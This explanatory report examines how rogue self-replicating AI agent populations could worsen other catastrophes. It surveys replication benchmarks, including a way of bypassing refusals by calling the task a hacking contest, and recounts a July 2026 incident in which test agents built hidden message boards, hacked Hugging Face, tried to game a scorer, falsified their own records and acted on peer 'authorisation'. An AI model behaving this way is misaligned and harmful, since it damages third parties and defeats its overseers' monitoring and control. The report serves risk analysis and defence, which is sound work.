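# How rogue AI populations would complicate other misalignment catastrophes

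## What a rogue AI population is and how it could worsen another catastrophe

A rogue AI population is a large number of rogue AI agents that keep themselves running and replace their losses without human help. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can run commands, log in to websites or rent a server over many steps. It becomes a rogue AI agent when it acts outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. Researchers have long worried about such populations, usually under the name autonomous replication and adaptation. A rogue AI population could become a catastrophe by itself. It could also make other catastrophes more likely or harder to stop while doing little harm of its own.

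The definition depends on whether anyone controls the agents, regardless of motive. It covers both a self-copying agent that someone releases on purpose and then cannot call back, and a model that copies itself out of a laboratory unprompted. This also avoids an argument about the word "rogue". In Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI*, a cyber security expert objects that capability is different from intent, and attributes one widely reported escape to careless engineers and a system that did what they told it to do. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, takes a graver view of the incidents of summer 2026. It lists deception, manipulation and scheming among the behaviours, and places the incidents at Level 2 on the institute's loss-of-control scale. The Loughborough expert may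 be right about motive, but an ordinary computer worm has no motives and can still be hard to remove.

A rogue AI population differs from a few loose agents in that it lasts. To last, it needs each copy to produce, on average, at least one working new copy before someone shuts it down, just as an infectious disease persists only if each case causes at least one more on average. If the average is above one, the population grows until it runs out of machines it can use. The average depends on how often copying attempts succeed and how many attempts each copy makes before someone removes it.

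What the agent has to copy also matters. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they make a very large file. An agent that carries its own weights needs a powerful machine, but once installed it depends on nobody. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that only have to copy a small set of text files. These agents, such as OpenClaw, consist of those files and an open-source program that uses a language model running elsewhere. But they depend more on outside resources, and a company that supplies the language model could presumably cut them off. The essay calls an existential threat from these agents unlikely, but predicts that they will do the kind of harm computer viruses do and be about as hard to shut down.

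### Breaking in, breaking out and getting away

By October 2026, people used the word "escape" for several different events. That month Oliver Sourbut, who had helped build a benchmark of self-replication, separated four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. An agent breaks in when it enters someone else's computers without permission. It breaks out when it leaves the environment its operators meant to confine it to. Full escape requires it to keep running where its operators cannot switch it off. An insider infiltrator stays inside the organisation that runs it and works against that organisation's wishes.

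AI models have already broken out of tests and into other systems. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, as Axios reported in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba had described a smaller case in December 2025, in which their experimental agent broke out of its test and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The agent had started to earn money, which a rogue population would need to pay for its computers if it didn't steal them.

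Anthropic's models broke into real systems during testing without escaping. The company had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test environments online, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic first disclosed three such incidents and later found a fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

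Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in its own tests. Scientific American reported that AISI staff counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs, and that no agent broke out of its sandbox. Some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. These leftovers matter little in a test, but a rogue population could use them to replace its losses.

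As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of full escape or of a self-sustaining AI population in the wild. This is weaker evidence that neither has happened than it seems, because Anthropic's search covered its own transcripts, and anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and run it where no developer keeps a record.

Insider infiltration is harder to assess. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, placed a tester inside Anthropic and reported in May 2026 on how AI companies use their unreleased models. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised the report as saying that models now had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside the companies that built them. This finding is about what models could do. A model that did this would skip the hardest step in starting a population, because the company already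 has the weights and the computers to run them.

### How near self-sustaining replication is

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark Sourbut worked on, divides self-replication into four jobs: obtaining resources, smuggling out the model's weights, installing them on new computers, and staying there for long periods. Black and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with installations that had to last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. AISI, where they worked, also declined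 to claim that a model able to pass every separate task could combine them.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a US nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined hacking and self-replication in one experiment, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set up an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. In a single prompt, they instructed the agent to break into the second machine, find login credentials there and install a complete working copy of a model, along with the software and instructions that made it an agent. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

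| Model doing the work | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 16 | 33% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. When those are included, GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of its 82 runs, succeeded about 15% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 72% of the time. Refusals offer little protection, though, because Air and colleagues could get round the Qwen models' refusals by presenting the job as a hacking contest or a safety test, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

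Even the older models found breaking in easier than copying themselves. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but got a copy working in only two. Almost all of Claude's improvement over the next nine months was in copying, which RepliBench had found to be a weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, is newer than any model in the table.

A rogue AI population needs copies that can make further copies. To test this, Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. At each step, the model found and exploited a different flaw, transferred its weights to the next machine, started the new copy and gave it the prompt. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the team stopped it. This was a demonstration, and the success rate in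 repeated trials was lower. When the larger Qwen model had to launch the next attack itself, without help from the experimenters' software, it produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, a copy would need about 16 attempts on average to produce one successor.

Sixteen attempts may not be many. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder, which is enough time for a few hundred attempts. They think the main bottleneck outside the experiment is probably finding vulnerable machines that also have large GPUs, the processors that run language models. The experimenters told the agent which machine to attack. They gave that machine one easy flaw, no firewall and no intrusion detection, and left the credentials where real websites rarely keep them. Every agent in the experiment also copied itself because a person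 told it to. Air and colleagues note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even though measured capability in those tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Other researchers have studied how rogue AIs could get machines to run on. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus, built by researchers at Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere, that runs its model on the GPUs of the computers it infects. Anthropic's warning of 12 October 2026 concerns replicators that would not need a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026) write in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from replicating on internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with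 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the separate steps of replication, but they make mistakes when they combine them. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test.

In that test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated Android devices in four trials out of five, according to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026). The researchers had left a debugging port open with no password, so they treat the result as an upper bound and add, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." GLM-5.2 spread a separate model with 8 billion parameters rather than its own weights, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Replicators that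 carry their own weights might follow soon after.

Zhou and Freeman's team networked fifteen TV boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them at 0.39 tokens a second, or about a minute for a twenty-word sentence. The researchers also calculated what two million hijacked devices could do, roughly the number in the Kimwolf botnet at its peak. According to the Chinese report, they could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined computing power of some 40 H100s, a common data-centre chip. That is very little computing power for an AI company, but a population like this would have no central point at which to shut it off, and it might double within days. Anthropic advised hardening systems against replicators and also preparing for a world where they are "here to stay", as ABC News reported in *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in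 small devices* (2026).

### How a population could add to another catastrophe

A rogue AI population with the computing power of forty chips is unlikely to conquer anything, but it could still matter a good deal if something else went wrong while it existed.

The most dramatic catastrophe that a rogue AI population could worsen is a coordinated takeover attempt, a planned effort by one or more AI systems to gain power that people could not take back. It could also worsen the harm from misaligned deployed systems, which are AI systems in authorised use whose aims differ from their operators' aims. War between states is a third possibility, because a government under cyberattack has to decide quickly who is responsible and may decide wrongly. A fourth is the gradual loss of human oversight, in which people hand decisions to machines one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until people can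 no longer take those decisions back.

A compounding factor is something that raises the probability or severity of a catastrophe like these without having to cause one itself. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the probability of a coordinated takeover attempt is 5%. It escapes detection 20% of the time, and an attempt that escapes detection succeeds 30% of the time. Attempts that defenders detect always fail. The risk of a successful takeover is then

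0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

Now add a rogue population. It takes no part in the attempt, but it sets off so many alarms that defenders miss the attempt half the time:

0.05 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.0075, or 0.75%.

The risk is two and a half times what it was, even though the population did no direct harm. Because the terms multiply, small increases in several of them produce a large increase in risk. If the population also provided somewhere to hide the resources used in the attempt, raising the chance of success from 30% to 40%, the risk would reach 1%.

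A world with a rogue AI population probably also has weak computer security and capable, poorly controlled models, which would make a takeover more likely even without the population. The population compounds the risk only by the amount the risk would fall if someone removed the population and changed nothing else. No real case cleanly isolates that amount, so each case can at best show that a particular step in the causal chain holds.

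There are eight pathways by which a population might have such an effect:

- Investigators cannot work out who or what carried out an operation, and the response comes late or hits the wrong target.
- A state or an AI system disguises its own operation as the work of rogue agents.
- A steady stream of minor incidents hides the signs of a graver threat, or wears out the people who would have to believe a warning.
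- Rogue agents give misaligned deployed systems help that those systems could not get from inside.
- People lose trust in legitimate AI agents, including ones they need.
- Organisations let defensive software act without waiting for human approval, and the defence does damage or becomes impossible to call off.
- Governments centralise control over AI in order to fight the population, which leaves a single point for someone, or something, to capture.
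- What rogue agents write ends up in the training data of later models and changes how those models behave.

A rogue population can also lower the risk of another catastrophe by prompting people to improve their defenses. Anthropic's incidents did limited damage, and they led the company to search hundreds of millions of transcripts that it might otherwise have left alone. A small outbreak on TV boxes could get manufacturers to close their debugging ports before a more capable AI exploited them. In the invented example, if defenders learn so much from the population that an attempt escapes detection only 10% of the time, the risk falls to 0.15%, half its original level. If that outcome and the bad one are equally likely, the average risk is 0.45%, which is still higher than with no population. With these numbers, the good outcome has to be three times as likely as the bad one for the two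 to cancel out. Defenders also have to learn these lessons before the takeover attempt.

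## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Attribution means working out who or what carried out an operation, and on whose behalf. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and for several days the company could not say whose agents they were. OpenAI, which was running them, didn't know either. On 21 July OpenAI identified the agents as its own models, which it could do because it held their records. A rogue AI population would have no owner who could identify it this way.

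### Two months of early signs

The behaviour behind the attack first appeared in training. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files stored online, but did not give it internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way to complete it. One of the few tools it could use was Artifactory, a store of software packages that many of OpenAI's agents shared. The agent failed to get online through Artifactory but managed to write a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store became an unplanned message board.

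By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they read on the message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the company's research network. The staff who responded traced the scan to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but they advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents, which by then had administrator control of Artifactory, sent it so much traffic that it crashed. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the crash did not know what the message board was or why it mattered, although other staff had come across it twice.

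After the board was erased, the agents used a different mechanism to build a new one, which was running within about a day of the restart. One possible reason is that the model that led the attack had trained while the old board was still readable. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of its training to 11 June, about a month after the first note. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests another reason, which is that the company had trained agents to work together on some tasks and they carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. On either explanation, part of what the earlier agents had started was now in the model's weights, so rebuilding a server could not remove it.

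### Four days in July

The test that resumed on 7 July was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a secret string, called a flag, from the program it attacks. Some tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board.

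*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from the agents' records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for both models to measure the most they could do.

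Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. The agents then spent most of their effort looking for a way to fool this scorer. They thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier runs that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained the flags, so they could have passed by handing in the ones they already had.

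On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal private files. By the afternoon a different agent could run its own commands there. Hundreds of agents stopped their own work to join the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

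At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. The attack faded, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

This abrupt stop shows that the agents were far from being a rogue AI population. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the agents ended when their runs did. New agents joined the board because OpenAI kept launching them, and no agent had to copy itself or pay for a server. In Sourbut's terms, the agents broke out of their test and into other companies' systems, but they never fully escaped. They were also pursuing a test score, so they had no particular reason to keep existing after the test ended. The attack is therefore much better evidence of what investigators can find out when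 a large group of agents attacks than of whether a rogue population could sustain itself, on which it provides little evidence.

### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had run from start to finish. The company had noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that picks out security signals worth a closer look.

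Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, too many for its staff to read quickly. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Zhou and Freeman later used in their replication test, on its own computers. GLM-5.2 agents read the whole log, reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated actions that had done real harm from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

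The sorting mattered because the company had to decide which passwords to replace, which servers to rebuild and which customers to warn. A longer report followed on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of that report, gives a total of about 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters, including 7,677 actions on 11 July.

Hugging Face's first disclosure does not explain what made an action a decoy, and some of the actions it labelled decoys may not have been meant to mislead anyone. The agents often got in each other's way. OpenAI quotes one complaining on the board that another agent's programs were blocking its own and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. When hundreds of agents repeat and obstruct each other's work, an investigator who assumes a single, well-organised attacker might mistake the traces for deliberate misdirection.

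Hugging Face had good evidence of what the attackers did, but it did not know which model they used. It thought the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one with no restrictions. Both possibilities suggest an outsider misusing a model, when in fact a leading AI company was testing its own unreleased model. Hugging Face was closer to the truth when it observed that the system seemed to be built on tools for security research.

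Hugging Face also reported the break-in to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, still did not name anyone responsible for the attack.

### How OpenAI found out that it was responsible

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research network. Staff connected the activity to an ExploitGym run but had no reason yet to link it to Hugging Face. They traced the agents' files to an account at an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping stolen material and attack tools. The files included Hugging Face credentials. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while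 responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

Some of the evidence against OpenAI was in Hugging Face's data. A server address is weak evidence by itself, because attackers often work through hijacked computers. These agents had hijacked another customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. The address became convincing evidence once OpenAI could match it with the credentials and its agents' activity.

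OpenAI (2026) said publicly on 21 July that its models were behind the attack. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear that day whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

The Record noted that OpenAI and Hugging Face had described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's admission as marketing until it was independently corroborated, since describing a model as too capable to contain also advertises it. The suspicion was reasonable, but the matching credentials are hard to dismiss, and Hugging Face had replaced two of them before OpenAI asked.

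The delay in attributing the attack probably allowed another problem to grow. While both companies were looking for an outside attacker, OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 19 July some of them gained administrator control of a research cluster and reached the credentials stored there. The same day, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had recognised its own agents in the disclosure of 16 July, it would have had three days to stop the tests, though it might not have used that time well, given how it had handled the warnings in May and June.

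### If nobody had owned the agents

Hugging Face had a record of what the agents did on its servers. OpenAI had the files in the storage account, the alerts from its own network and the agents' written reasoning. Neither company identified the culprit until their staff compared this evidence.

If the same agents had been running on rented or hijacked computers, with no company behind them, Hugging Face would have found the same sort of clues, but they would have led to other people who had been hacked. The storage account belonged to a stranger whose login the agents had found online, and the server address would have belonged to another victim. Nobody would have received an alert about their own agents and called to have credentials cancelled.

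If the agents carried their own weights, the police might also seize a machine and find the model on it, perhaps with its instructions. They could then identify the model, but they might not learn who had started it, because anyone can download an open-weight model. They might not learn whether that person still had any control over it either.

Investigators would find it hardest to establish that the agents had no owner. To the victim, agents without an owner look much like agents whose owner is keeping quiet, as a criminal gang or a hostile state certainly would. Two matching credentials led investigators to OpenAI, but they would have to rule out every possible owner before concluding that the agents had none.

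| Question | Hugging Face on 16 July | With OpenAI's records | If the agents had no owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | Mostly known | Known in more detail | Mostly known |
| Which model were they using? | Unknown | A research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Perhaps known, if police seize a machine |
| Who was responsible for them? | Unknown | OpenAI | Nobody, which is very hard to prove |
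| Why did they attack? | Unknown | Mainly to learn how a test was scored | Guesswork, unless the agents' reasoning survives |
| How could people stop them? | Lock them out of Hugging Face | End the test runs | Find and clean every machine |

Hugging Face could close the flaws and replace its passwords without knowing who had attacked it. But governments may have to decide whether to retaliate before they know who is behind an attack, as the players did in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

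### How the agents worked together

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, and they published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they all installed software from the same store and could see traces of what the others had fetched. Late on 8 July an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for help where others might see it. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Unknown to PHASEONE10841, other agents had started a smaller message board that afternoon. Two groups had the same idea within hours of each other, so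 it can't have been a rare accident.

The next morning a new agent joined with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes on everything the agents on the board had learned so far. The new agent, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

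Some of this work required an agent to give up its own chance of passing. For example, an agent had to submit its answer and end its run to find out how the scorer behaved, so only the other agents could benefit from the result. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents that were almost out of budget and persuade them to do this. Several agreed, and a few described the choice as altruistic in their reasoning. Other researchers have tested whether agents will help each other even when doing so harms their own interests. These agents did so unprompted, although OpenAI had trained the main model for teamwork, and many of the volunteers thought they had already failed.

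The agents also developed rules that let an agent veto a plan or ask others to hold off from using a shared resource. But anyone could post to the board under any name, so agents couldn't be sure who had written a message. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day at least 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. This didn't fully solve the problem, because at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

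After 13 July, a new group of agents found the board and began signing their messages because of what they read there. This, the notes for PHASEONE[big] and the key material in Artifactory show that knowledge and access outlasted the agents that had obtained them. A rogue AI population that lost most of its members in a clean-up could recover faster if the survivors or new arrivals found what the others had left. In July, everything the agents had left was on servers that OpenAI controlled and eventually shut down.

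### Agents that refused

Most of the agents knew the attack was wrong, or at least that it was not part of their task. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that OpenAI intended it to hack Hugging Face. Yet as the attack accelerated on 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

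Agents also set aside doubts when other agents told them to continue. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers because neither the system nor the user had asked for it. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, although no human had given any, and carried on.

At least one agent noticed that another had probably uploaded the malicious datasets, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away from it. OpenAI quotes others that looked at the board and also declined to take part. Some agents took part but rejected particular actions. The agent that had found the stolen credentials and uploaded the first malicious dataset vetoed another agent's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. It called this social engineering, and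 the other agent dropped the idea.

None of the agents told a human. The investigators searched all the records for attempts to do so, and found between three and six agents that had briefly considered it. Some of these thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. The refusals kept a few agents out of the attack, but they gave OpenAI no warning. The case gives little reason to expect that well-behaved agents would report a rogue population, though OpenAI had not given these agents an obvious way to do so.

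### Records that the agents could alter

The agents worked hard to alter the records of their own actions, because they believed the scorer would read them and wanted it to see an honest-looking solution. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined (about 7%), an agent had succeeded in falsifying the record. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler ones, and an earlier search for deception had missed the tampering.

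Agents also thought often about how to get past automated security checks at both companies. They seldom wrote about hiding from people, perhaps because they gave little thought to people at all. The clearest exceptions were a few misleading descriptions that made malicious uploads to Hugging Face look routine. Agents that expected a human investigation might behave differently.

For attribution, it matters more that the figure was above zero than that it was 7%. OpenAI could identify its agents because it had records it could mostly trust. If agents learn to alter such records well, even an owner who wants to help may be unable to say what happened. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems.

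Investigators took longest to learn why the agents attacked. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had wanted the answers to the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood concluded five weeks later that most had mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and told Fortune that the agents had known how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. The two motives overlap. When the investigators had a model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it found some interest in the scorer in 97 and some interest in answers or earlier runs in 89.

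Nobody stood to gain from the attack, including the agents, because the check they were trying to beat did not exist. Asking who stood to gain, as investigators of ordinary crimes often do, would therefore not have led to the agents. Without the agents' written reasoning, an investigator would have had almost no chance of guessing their motive, and might well have assumed a more sensible one, such as espionage, and searched for the wrong culprit.

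### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation. The investigators could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the first message board in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They answered seven agreed questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

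They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. OpenAI let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, though their private report had contained over a hundred.

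The investigators struggled to get a complete picture even with the owner's help. They began their first visit with about 80 transcripts. By the second they had about 285, but these turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. They asked for more, and on the third visit they received enough to cover just over 90%. They did not discover until then that agents had altered some of the records.

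Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators warn that it may have made the deception look milder than it was. They saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

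On the forum LessWrong, where METR posted *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, several commenters thought these terms were unacceptable. One said that the investigation had too few people and too narrow a scope, and that relying on an implicated model would fail completely if the models really were conspiring. Another said that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse to invite the investigators back. This commenter wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. A third argued that METR should have withdrawn once it was clear that the agents had begun cooperating before the period METR was allowed to study.

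METR's own earlier proposal supports some of this. After the attack, METR called for investigations into the motives behind such behaviour and how training produces them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigation covered the motives but not how training produced them.

The METR and Redwood team acknowledge in their report that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions. They also say that, apart from what they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, and they credit it with inviting them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out.

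The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control for the report to settle why its models behaved as they did. Forlini also noted that OpenAI's own report left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. The attribution of the attack to OpenAI's agents is much better supported, because Hugging Face had logged the same credentials, storage account and server address before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

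## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise: how the wrong culprit leads to the wrong response

In July 2026, five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission, and no government had to decide on a military response during that time. RAND, a US research organisation, had already asked people to make that kind of decision in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players advised a fictional US president after a deadly cyberattack without knowing who was behind it. The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and they thought the right response to one culprit would rule out the right response to another.

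### How the exercise worked

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who prepare security advice for the US president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and an expert briefed the players at the start of each turn.

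In the first turn, an unknown attacker has struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The second turn, set a week later, opens with confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate. These agents amount to a rogue AI population far more powerful than the replicators that Anthropic warned about in October 2026.

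Fifty people took part, with a different group for each run. About two thirds were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The rest were current or former US officials, some of whom had held posts like the ones they played.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
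| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

### What the players wanted to do

All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, and above all whether it was China. If it was, the players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent could spread.

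The players judged that they could not do both. A government rushing forces towards Taiwan can hardly ask Beijing to help it search the world's networks. Changing course later would also be difficult, because Chinese officials who had just watched the United States prepare for war would have little reason to trust its request for help.

The players therefore looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the computer defences of critical infrastructure and the armed forces, including commanders' communication systems. They also wanted to isolate data centres the attacker might have compromised and prepare ways to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But in every run, players questioned whether the United States could shut down so many machines at once, and many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent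 that had already spread so widely.

The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, including preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. This is worrying if the attacker is a rogue AI population, because its attacks might never clearly end.

They asked for ways to find out quickly where an AI agent had come from, who owned it and whether the attack was an accident. AI companies have much of the expertise for this, and the government would also need information from the operators of the affected networks.

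The conflict over China came up in all four runs. Four discussions can show what experienced people worry about, but not how often a real government would choose the wrong response. Smith and colleagues do not count how many players favoured each option, and RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. The players had two hours and knew that nobody had really died. They all played American officials, so the exercise provides no evidence of how Chinese officials would have interpreted an American mobilisation. RAND also told the players, after only a week of game time, that the agents definitely had no controller, which real investigators might never be able to establish.

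### What it costs not to know

To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose the president's advisers think there is a 60% chance that China carried out the attack, a 20% chance that terrorists did and a 20% chance that rogue agents did. The government can confront China, cooperate with China, or wait. It would strengthen its defences in all three cases.

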